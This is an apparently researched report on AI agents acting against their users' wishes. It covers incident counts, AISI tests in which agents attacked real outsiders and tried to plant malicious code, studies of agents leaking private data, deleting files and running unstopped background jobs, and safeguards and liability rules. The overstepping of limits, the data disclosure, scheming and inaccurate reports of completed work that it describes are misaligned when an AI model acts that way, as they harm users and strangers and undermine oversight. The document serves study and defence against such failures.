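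The researchers were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developers or users intend. They also counted actions that were only covert or only contrary to the user's wishes, so their collection includes ordinary disobedience, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone, and deception in a chat that had no outside effect. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes everything in the collection as "real-world cases" and reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, funded the study.

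Most of the 698 incidents are weaker than that description suggests, and 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that misconduct is more likely than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the account's credibility is in some doubt. Only one incident, the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9. The claim that nobody asked for that post rests on the word of an anonymous operator.

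Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two people had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two people. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect a very small error rate, which would matter because qualifying reports are so rare. If Claude wrongly accepted one unsuitable report in 400, about 460 of the 895 reports, or half, would be mistakes.

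The count also misses many incidents. Someone whose assistant sends one odd email may not use X, take a screenshot or want to post about it. The researchers found far fewer such incidents in conventional databases than on X, and they expect that other sites, such as Reddit, would yield more. The true number is therefore probably well above 698, even if many of the 698 were counted by mistake.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, possible reports rose only 1.7-fold and posts with a negative reaction to AI 1.3-fold, so people complaining more about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But neither comparison allows for growth in the use of agents. OpenClaw spread to millions of installations from late January, shortly before the last month began, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January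 and mid-February. The word "increasingly" in the OECD's title is accurate for the number of reports, but it hasn't been established that any given agent causes incidents more often than before.

### AISI's 122 runs

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI had agents attempt cyber security challenges 122 times. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

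*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the dates suggest the activity had gone on for days.

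The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16%, which overstates the share of runs because some contained several actions. The 8% is imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 14%.

An average across models is misleading here. AISI tested seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and five of them had no problem runs. If each model had made the same number of attempts, Mythos 5 would have made about 17 and accounted for eight or nine of the 10 problem runs. Its rate would then be around half, compared with zero for most of the others. These estimates could change a good deal if the attempts were split unevenly.

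AISI's conditions were also very different from ordinary use. It gave the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and asked them to break into systems. An agent that attacked the wrong target was therefore misapplying a method it had been asked to use, whereas an assistant selling a keyboard has no such task. The runs do show that a capable agent can target real outsiders when neither its operators nor an attacker told it to. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare statistics portal shows the same, and its task was only to research health spending.

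### Tasks designed to provoke mistakes

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested for errors that are more like those of a personal assistant. The researchers, from Microsoft, the University of California, Riverside, and NVIDIA, studied "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The tasks fall into three equal groups:

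- **Missing context.** A harmless instruction becomes harmful because of something the agent finds along the way. In one task, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the file also contains private notes.
- **Ambiguity.** The instruction leaves out something important. Told to run a script that tidies a folder, the agent finds two scripts, and the wrong one deletes every file.
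- **Contradictory or impossible goals.** One user asks for a disk partition of 20,000 gigabytes. Some agents tried so hard to make one that the computer would no longer start.

Across nine models, the agents' reasoning or proposed actions pointed towards the bad outcome in 80.8% of runs, and the agents fully carried it out in 41.3%. The lower figure gets less attention but is closer to a count of actual incidents, because the higher one also includes failed attempts, such as an agent trying to leak a file without succeeding.

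The gap between heading for the bad outcome and completing it was largest for the weakest models. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, headed for the bad outcome in 88.8% of runs but completed it in only 17.7%. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to limited ability, not caution. Claude Opus 4 headed for the bad outcome least often, in 63.3% of runs, but completed it in 38.9%. Making agents more competent could therefore increase the harm unless their judgment also improves. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

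A model judged the results. On 48 runs that people had also labelled, it caught every case of blind goal-directedness, but about one in 11 of the cases it flagged was a false alarm. The 80.8% figure may therefore be several points too high.

The larger problem is that the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. That is sensible for a test that compares models, but it means the percentage reflects the tasks as much as the agents. If a share *q* of ordinary errands contains such a trap, and agents complete the harmful action in 41.3% of those, the traps cause harm in 0.413 × *q* of all errands. The study does not estimate *q*. The traps would cause harm in about one errand in 240 if one in 100 contained a trap, and in about one in 240,000 if one in 100,000 did.

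### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a less controlled test of six OpenClaw agents, which had email accounts, long-term memory and broad control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper reports 11 case studies of failure and several in which the agents resisted these attempts.

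An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but when asked for the emails themselves, it handed them over with the number and bank details included. Another agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Both failures resemble the one at the Manchester meetup, where Gaskell refused to name the reporters and then released its logs. But these strangers were deliberately manipulating the agents, so the cases are closer to attacks than to everyday accidents.

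Some of the behaviour needed less provocation. An agent called Ash posted an account of its first week of emailing that named six researchers without their consent. A researcher trying to cause a loop asked Ash to keep a file updated and monitor it. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete.

The researchers also got two agents to reply to each other for at least nine days, which used about 60,000 tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price, those tokens would cost between 30 cents and $1.80, although the agents ran on a different model. The supposed $47,000 loop lasted 11 days, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost.

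People can easily misread what an agent is doing. In an earlier episode, the owner of two agents panicked at what looked like an endless conversation and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages. If the owner had posted a screenshot at the time, it could easily have been counted as a case of misbehaviour.

Shapira and colleagues chose which cases to write up, so dividing the failures by the total number of cases wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate. They say they weren't trying to estimate one. They wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each. They also found that the agents rarely worked on their own initiative and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, perhaps partly because the scheduling software often failed. Agents that act less often have fewer chances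 to cause harm unsupervised, so a more reliable product could produce more incidents with the same model.

### Why the rates can't be carried over

| Source | What it counts | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irreversible tool calls | Sampled tool calls | 0.8% |
| Transluce | Sessions with a seriously weakened check | Recorded coding sessions | 1.9% |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Distinct incidents | Possible reports on X | 0.4% |
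| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned action online | Runs of hacking challenges | 8% |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Runs that completed a harmful action | Runs of tasks built to provoke it | 41% |
| Shapira and colleagues | Case studies of failure | Nothing | No rate |

The results differ about a hundredfold but are compatible because they measure different things. The 41% can be read as the chance that an assistant will misbehave only if every errand contains a trap. Treating the 0.8% as the risk of harm assumes that every irreversible email was a mistake.

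The average errand is probably safer than the test tasks, since most errands contain no trap and the filters are normally on. But tests can also miss problems. Shayegani and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps, which could hide failures that appear only in longer runs. Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail after working long enough, by her account, for compaction to drop her instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

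### What the evidence supports together

Transluce's recorded programming sessions provide the most specific estimate of frequency. Agents took serious unapproved actions in roughly one or two of every hundred sessions, as judged by a model. Posts on X suggest that such behaviour extends well beyond the cases in the news, because hundreds of reports would remain even if half were errors. In tests, the behaviour became common, at least for some models, when a task contained a trap or the usual filters were off.

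The evidence isn't enough to estimate how often personal assistants send unwanted messages or make unwanted purchases or disclosures. Muse had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, and Matt Robb's keyboard sale involved one documented disclosure, so the rate was at least about one per 2.8 million downloads. That minimum isn't very useful, because the true rate could be thousands of times higher without contradicting any evidence in this report.

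Small studies can't give a precise rate for a rare harm. If one session in 10,000 led to an unapproved payment, 122 runs would have about a 1% chance of including any such payment, and 8,600 sessions would include fewer than one on average. When a study finds no cases in *n* independent sessions, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*. For 8,600 sessions, that limit is about one in 2,900, a rate that would still cause regular incidents in a product with millions of users.

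Companies have records on a more suitable scale. For a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. If harm occurred in one session in 10,000, a sample that size would contain about 40 cases, enough for a rough estimate. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs, so even larger searches are evidently possible. Recognising the cases would be harder, because the log of an unwanted email can look exactly like that of a wanted one unless the user complains.

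## Which safeguards would have stopped these cases?

The DN42 operator learned about the oversized servers from a card charge about a day after the agent rented them. A budget alert might not have come much sooner, because cloud companies calculate charges well after customers incur them.

### Why budget alerts arrive late

AWS budget alerts rely on cost data that, according to InfoQ, can lag actual use by up to 24 hours. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may pass their threshold before it can notify them. At about $270 an hour, the DN42 agent would have used up a $100 budget in 22 minutes, and could have spent another $3,200 if the next update came 12 hours later.

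Microsoft's cloud, Azure, can be slower still. Cost data usually takes 8 to 24 hours to appear, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, and Azure compares it with the budget only once every 24 hours. In the worst case, nearly two days of spending could go unchecked, which would cost about $13,000 at the DN42 rate.

AWS records the action itself much faster, and a new server appears in its activity log within minutes. If the DN42 operator had received an alert about large servers after ten minutes, seen it and acted on it immediately, the bill would have been about $45. This method also works only if there is a distinctive event to watch for. Albergotti's agent repeated the same ordinary work for weeks and never started a server.

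### Hard caps on spending

A hard cap makes the host refuse further requests once spending reaches the limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers have to switch on "Enforce a hard limit" as well as enter a monthly figure. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists automatic monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's usage tier, and customers can set lower ones. Mistral AI, a French model developer, suspends access at a monthly limit, according to its *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

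Cloud companies, which also rent out servers and storage, offer less protection against unexpected bills. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps for four services, including the Gemini API. Azure has a spending limit for subscriptions that come with credit, such as free trials, but Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* explains that pay-as-you-go customers can't turn it on.

| Provider | Hard cap | What it leaves out |
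|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly, for an organisation or project, if switched on | A small overshoot |
| Anthropic | Monthly and automatic, or lower if the customer chooses | Customers on the Custom tier |
| Mistral AI | Monthly, for a workspace | Workspaces with no limit set |
| Google Cloud | Monthly, for one project and one of four services | Servers and storage already running |
| AWS | None in its budget tool, which sends alerts and can block new resources | Resources already running |
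| Microsoft | Only on subscriptions with included credit | Pay-as-you-go subscriptions, which get alerts |

Because of these gaps, Google's caps would have left the agent's servers in the DN42 case running and adding to the bill. The gaps exist because shutting down a customer's servers or storage can interrupt a business or lose its data, whereas refusing a request to a model destroys nothing. Azure does stop virtual machines when a free account's credit runs out, so a cap on servers is possible for customers who would accept the interruption.

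In the $453 Codex case, the developer's $600 monthly limit didn't prevent a bill of $812.47, probably because OpenAI's limits were only alerts at the time. When OpenAI introduced project limits in May 2024, it said it would reject requests above them (Willison, 2024). A customer later found that a project with a $1 limit kept working after a warning email, and reported in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that support staff had confirmed the change. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) dates the return of hard limits to 22 July, three days after the developer's scripts ran. Baker gives no source for the date, and he writes for a company that helps firms track their software spending.

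A working $600 cap would have reduced this loss but not prevented it. The rest of the July bill came to about $359, so if those charges came first, the scripts would have spent about $241 before the cap stopped them. The cap would also have stopped the developer's own application, which used the same key, for the rest of July. OpenAI warns customers about such interruptions.

Each cap also covers only one company's charges. The same scripts used a Gemini key, and OpenAI can't limit what Google bills. Even within one company, a cap can miss some usage. Anthropic warns that a limit on a customer's default workspace might not count usage from agents Anthropic hosts, or some Claude Code usage, although the organisation-wide limit counts both.

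Google's monthly spending caps reset automatically at the start of each month, so an agent that is still retrying a failed call could then start spending again.

### Limits on a single run

A monthly spending cap high enough for normal work still lets an agent spend the whole amount in one night. Anthropic therefore lets companies that route Claude through its gateway set daily or weekly caps for each developer, and warns that without such caps "one runaway agent fleet" could spend everything the organisation has committed.

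A step limit is narrower still. The harness stops a run after a fixed number of cycles. AWS's agent-hosting service, AgentCore, ends a run after 75 cycles or one hour by default, but sets no default limit on tokens. The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, would send 6.3 million input tokens in 75 steps. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $32 before caching, compared with $209 for 200 steps.

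A limit of 75 steps might have held Albergotti's loss to a single $5 top-up, if each step cost the estimated 6 cents and nothing restarted the agent. Codex's goal mode restarts the model almost immediately after each turn, so a limit that resets every turn would achieve very little. The limit has to cover the whole job, including any sub-agents.

A retry limit stops an agent after a set number of failed attempts at the same call. With a limit of five, the accounting agent that reportedly made 15,000 calls over one corrupted record would have stopped at a cost of about $17. But if the calls came from many runs at once, each with its own counter, the total could still have been large. A limit shared across runs addresses this. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes sending all of a company's agents through one gateway, which applies rate limits to each user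 across every tool and model behind it. The security company Forcepoint recommends "circuit breakers" that cut off a workload before its costs compound, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*.

These limits end some useful jobs too early, since a long task may need 76 steps and a website that is down now may work in ten minutes. Companies have tried softer versions. The software company Domino Data Lab gives each employee a monthly token budget and lets them approve more for themselves, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. Ramp, which sells expense software, doesn't let staff use the most advanced models for jobs that repeat overnight, such as a daily news briefing. Supervising agents also costs money. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that monitor other agents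 than on the original application.

Payment limits work in a similar way. In August 2026, AWS released a payment service that enforces limits on how much an agent may spend and for how long, according to NCFA (2026). It would not necessarily have stopped the Manchester catering order, because an agent with an email account can order food and promise to pay later. No money passes through the service until the invoice arrives.

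### Narrower and shorter access

Narrow credentials block the harmful action regardless of the model's output. In InfoQ's article on DN42, the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt recommends rules that block expensive server types in any account an agent uses. Such a rule would have stopped the agent from starting any of its 48-processor servers. The agent might then have started many small ones, but a hundred of the $5-a-month servers that DN42 members thought sufficient would have cost only about $17 for the day.

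Limiting the agent's access would have been an equally simple remedy in several other cases. With read-only access, Summer Yue's agent could have suggested deletions but not made any. PocketOS lost its database through a token meant for managing internet domains, which would not have happened if the token had worked only for domains. Boyd's agent could have delivered his news digest with permission to message only him. The Codex scripts would have had no key to use if the developer had kept the application's settings file out of the agent's folder.

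Short-lived credentials expire without anyone having to act, but they have to expire before the damage gets large. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire the following week, and a week at $270 an hour is about $45,000. Expiry also doesn't switch off servers that are already running.

Revoking a credential can stop an agent in an emergency, but it may also disrupt other sessions. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore user describes halting an agent by withdrawing its permission to call the model. This worked within 30 to 60 seconds but also broke every other session that used the same permission. Giving each agent its own credential avoids this problem.

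Narrow access takes work to set up and makes an agent less useful for unplanned tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If Yue had liked the agent's suggestions, she would eventually have had to give it permission to delete. Narrower access wouldn't have helped with the keyboard sale, because Muse needed the address. In the gym case, the fault was in the booking software, and only the gym's supplier could have added the missing check.

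### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

Software outside the model can check the server size, recipient or amount in each request against a fixed rule and refuse any request that breaks it. This check works however many steps the agent has taken, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if it survives compaction and the model follows it. AWS recommends enforcing budgets and caps on tool calls outside the model, at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

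The rule is limited to what software can recognise. A program can easily check whether a payment exceeds $50, but it can't reliably tell whether an email will embarrass its sender or whether a buyer seems trustworthy. An instruction may be the only practical control for those judgments, short of asking the user.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another source, as OpenAI's agent did when it turned to the Medicare portal after another site refused to give it data. Restricting access to one source is therefore much less effective if the agent has credentials for another.

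### Confirmation steps and approval fatigue

A confirmation step enforced by software could have stopped the email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account, the message with Robb's address and the cancellation at the Melbourne gym, if the user understood the request. The request would have had to be specific, such as "Send your home address to this buyer?", because "Allow Muse to reply?" would have given Robb very little information. In the gym case, Bird would have needed to see that the agent was about to cancel another member's place, and a raw command to the booking software might not have made that clear.

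People may also approve requests without reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

According to the blog Hyrax, human testers in a test run by Anthropic caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that screens each command, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

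If these results hold in ordinary use, adding human review to the classifier makes little difference. If the human and the classifier miss commands independently, together they would let through about 9.5%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. However, Anthropic sells the product, and no independent group seems to have repeated the test. Testers may also be less attentive than people whose own files are at risk. The commands came from programming work, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier would have flagged sending a street address to a buyer.

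Anthropic responded by making automatic review the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. This may well catch more dangerous commands, but it also means that no person approves the commands. Anthropic's earlier *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because the busiest programmers choose auto mode.

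For personal assistants, asking for approval less often seems a better remedy than never asking. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although they approve nearly every individual command. Some rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently do read the plans. Anthropic's earlier study classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about once every 125 calls. The harness would need to recognise those calls reliably, which could be hard because an email can look routine until someone reads it.

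### Delayed sending and undo

With delayed sending, the harness holds each message for a set time and sends it unless the user cancels. The user can then intervene without having to approve every message. A ten-minute hold with a notification might have let Stanton stop Instinct's email. The hold would have helped Boyd more if the harness had also paused when the queue grew unusually long, because cancelling 500 messages one by one is tedious.

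A delay helps only if the user checks in time. Robb learned about the buyer's visit late at night, so a short delay might have ended before then. Delays also make an assistant worse at anything that depends on quick replies, such as bargaining with a buyer who is talking to other sellers.

Undo works after the action, so it is better suited to deletions than to messages. Moving mail to the trash gave Yue a good chance of recovering it. PocketOS had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the database, so backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. At the gym, the software could have held a cancelled place for an hour before giving it away. The drawback would have been small, but the gym's supplier would have had to build the feature, because an agent's harness can't restore a place in someone else's system.

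### What changed afterwards, and whether it works

Vendors made changes after some incidents, though it is often unclear whether the incidents prompted them. OpenClaw added two of the phrases Yue had typed to its list of stop commands. After the Meta forum incident, the engineer involved proposed that agents be required to ask permission before acting for a user, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents compiled by the security vendor Oso. Oso doesn't report whether Meta adopted the proposal.

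*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced Google's first caps on Gemini spending in March. Seven months earlier, a fault in Google's billing system, rather than an agent, had charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they never used, according to PPC Land (2026). Google later extended caps to more of its cloud. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) describes a Japanese reseller's test in July, in which the warning emails arrived and the service stopped at the limit. The test confirms that the cap works, but it doesn't show how much a fast-spending agent could run up before the service stops.

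There is much less evidence from real incidents. Kumar and colleagues found no public information on how a control performed in 390 of their 487 records, or 80%. In those cases, there may have been no control, a control may have failed, or nobody may have asked. A success rate based on the other 97 records would be too low, because a control that blocks a harmful action usually leaves no incident to report.

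The judgments here about which safeguard would have stopped which case are inferences from how the safeguards work. They are fairly reliable for a rule that rejects large servers, but much less so for a confirmation step, which depends on the user's attention. A company that runs a popular assistant could measure the effect of a confirmation step by giving it to a random half of its users. If each half had 400,000 sessions and harm normally occurred in one session in 10,000, a step that halved the harm would result in about 20 cases, compared with about 40 in the other half. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

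## Who pays for the harm, and who has to report it?

In most documented cases, whoever first suffered the loss had to bear it. The best reported outcome for a user was in the DN42 case, where AWS cut the operator's bill by 71%. None of the reports gives a reason for the reduction, which may have been goodwill. The operator had wanted a full refund, arguing in a message quoted by commenters on the technology forum Hacker News that "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human".

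Reed Albergotti got nothing back on his bill of nearly $500. He had Codex write to OpenAI's customer service, then relayed messages between Codex and the company's support chatbot. Albergotti, a technology editor, reached a person only by contacting OpenAI's press office, which an ordinary customer would be less likely to do. He calls the bill "entirely avoidable". OpenAI's *Service credit terms* make sales of prepaid credit final except where the law requires a refund.

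Strangers fared worse because they had no account with anyone and nobody to ask for a refund. The gym member in Melbourne lost a place on a waiting list, and Boyd's contacts received unwanted messages. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Matt Robb and the man who came for his keyboard later made amends, but they settled it between themselves.

### What users agree to

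OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions their dots take, the content they share and the transactions they make. Users must also set suitable limits and review their dots' actions and communications. If a payment goes wrong, users must promptly take it up with their bank or payment provider. OpenAI added the clause on dots on 30 September 2026, the day after it announced them, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

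Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf. Users acknowledge that these actions may not work as intended, and agree not to rely on them without independent confirmation. Confirmation is useful for work that users can check before relying on it, such as a spreadsheet, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

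The same terms exclude Anthropic's liability as far as the law allows, then limit whatever remains to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI's limit is $100 or 12 months' payments, which would be $240 for the same subscriber. An order like the Manchester catering one, at about $1,900, would be nearly eight times even the $240 limit.

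Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users also agree to indemnify the company, which means covering its costs, for claims that arise from Claude's actions. If a stranger sued Anthropic over a message an agent sent, Anthropic could try to recover its costs from the user. Separate commercial terms apply instead to people who connect OpenClaw to Claude with an API key.

Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), similarly says that each person "stays in control" and decides how much access the Muse agent gets, but it is not a contract. Muse's purchases go through Link, a payment service from Stripe, according to Gear Live (2026). The British version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes the user, not Stripe, responsible for purchases. After Meta bought Moltbook, it made the site's users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook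 Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

Loyal Agents compared four consumer AI products and found that none of their terms included a duty of loyalty or care towards the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. However, courts can refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that clauses putting all responsibility on the user may be open to challenge on this ground.

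### Contracts made by software

Under United States law, an agent can probably commit its user to a purchase. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting an action or responding to electronic records without a person's review. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. If Robb had lived in a state that has adopted the act, Muse's acceptance of an offer for his keyboard might have obliged him to sell it.

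Under the act's exception for mistakes, a person can cancel a transaction if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. A company can't remove this right in its terms. An agent that asks before buying gives the person that chance, which makes the purchase harder to cancel. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the exception as a reason for companies to include confirmation prompts and purchase limits.

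The exception may not cover these incidents. It applies to an error that a person makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. When the user's own agent orders the wrong thing, the seller can argue that no person made an error. The user must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods and take no benefit from them, so a user who ate the eggs that Operator bought would have no claim under it.

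### Disputing a payment

Someone who finds an unwanted charge will usually call the bank first. In the United States, how much they get back depends on whether the payment was "unauthorized". According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a customer who reports an unauthorized debit card payment or bank transfer within two days loses at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most $500. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorized.

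These limits may not apply if the customer gave the card or login to another person who then went beyond their instructions. The customer bears that loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the order was for $1,900 and the customer reported it the next day, they could lose the full $1,900 instead of $50.

It is unclear whether an AI agent falls under this exception. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so a user could argue that software is neither. But the regulation also defines an unauthorized transfer as one that a person other than the customer initiated. If the software isn't a person, the bank could answer that the customer made the payment using a tool. The question is harder for a hosted assistant, because the user has arguably given the card to the company that runs it.

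Credit card rules limit the customer's loss to $50, unless whoever made the charge had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, whether letting an agent shop gives it that authority. The association represents banks, which would bear many of these losses if agents lacked that authority. Charges like Albergotti's are even harder to dispute, because he had agreed to let OpenAI top up his account automatically.

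Citi changed its terms in November 2026 to make customers responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had already done. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, this applies even if someone hacks the agent, but not to AI tools that Citi itself provides. The shopping chain Target treats purchases through an agent as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). The same article notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer law. A bank can't make customers waive their protection for unauthorized transfers, but it can still argue that a transfer by an agent was authorized.

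A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A customer who regrets buying a laptop could make the same complaint as one whose agent bought the wrong laptop. American Express has nevertheless agreed to cover mistaken purchases by agents, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only card provider that does so.

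Users may lose payment protections without noticing. Card networks voluntarily offer more protection than the law requires, including ways to reverse a disputed charge. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay through newer systems, such as digital currencies, that don't have the same rules.

### The Air Canada chatbot

No court ruling on these incidents has emerged. Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay the difference. The tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

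Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The DN42 operator's request for a refund relied on much the same idea.

The case is only an analogy. The chatbot gave wrong information but took no action, and this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada used the chatbot to deal with the public, so its nearest equivalent is the user whose agent emails strangers, not the company that trained the model. If the reasoning carries over, the Manchester caterer could hold the organisers to their order even if they blamed the agent for it. The decision doesn't help the organisers recover the money from the agent's maker.

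### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive seems more promising for users, because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances can presume that the product was defective. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

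However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial losses, such as an unexpected API bill, and privacy infringements, such as an exposed address, don't give rise to liability by themselves. An unwanted email usually doesn't injure anyone or damage property.

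The clause on data comes closest to covering these cases. It might cover someone whose agent permanently destroyed family photographs, but not a person in Summer Yue's position who could restore the mail from the trash for free, or PocketOS, whose database was for business use. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is also exempt, and this may include OpenClaw itself.

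If this had happened in Europe, and a buyer had used the address Muse sent to come to Robb's door and hurt him, the directive could have applied. Robb would still have had to show that sending the address was a defect in the product and not a use of the permission he had granted.

American product liability law has a similar gap, since it generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium also doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against agent providers, because of legal costs and arbitration clauses that keep users from suing as a group.

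### Should the user or the maker pay?

Some argue that the user should pay because the user decides what the agent can access. Permissions in Muse can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. The user also knows things that the agent's maker doesn't, such as whether a buyer seems trustworthy. If someone else covered the losses, users would have less reason to set limits, and some would blame an agent for purchases they had made themselves, which would raise prices for everyone else.

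The reply is that companies ask users for supervision that their products are designed to make unnecessary. OpenAI's terms require users to review what a dot does, but people want an agent that keeps working while they are asleep or busy. Asking users for approval more often leads to approval fatigue, and even a user who sets the permissions, as Robb did, can misread them.

The main argument for making the maker pay is that it sees errors across all its users and can correct a default setting for all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 gets an unapproved $500 bill each year. The expected loss is 5 cents per user, or $50,000 for a million users. If each user spent ten minutes setting a spending limit, their time would be worth $3.3 million in total at $20 an hour. A default limit would be worthwhile if it cost the maker and its users less than $50,000 a year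 in total.

Given these numbers, an individual user can reasonably ignore the settings, which weakens the argument that the victim should have known better. The maker could refund every such bill at a cost of 5 cents per user, plus the cost of checking claims.

Makers can answer that a default limit interrupts people who want a long job to finish. Some losses have little to do with defaults. The DN42 operator gave an agent full access to AWS, and no setting in the agent could have made that safe. Volunteers who publish free software have no income to pay refunds from, so a strict rule could leave users with only large companies' products.

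The maker's position is weakest when a product doesn't do what the company promised. According to Gear Live, Meta has advertised that Muse asks permission before it sends mail or buys something. If Muse bought something without asking, the user would have relied on a safeguard that failed, and American regulators can treat misleading product claims as a deceptive practice. Users have the weakest case when they turned a safeguard off or gave the agent much broader access than the job needed. Robb's case falls in between, because he chose the permission but its label didn't make the consequences clear.

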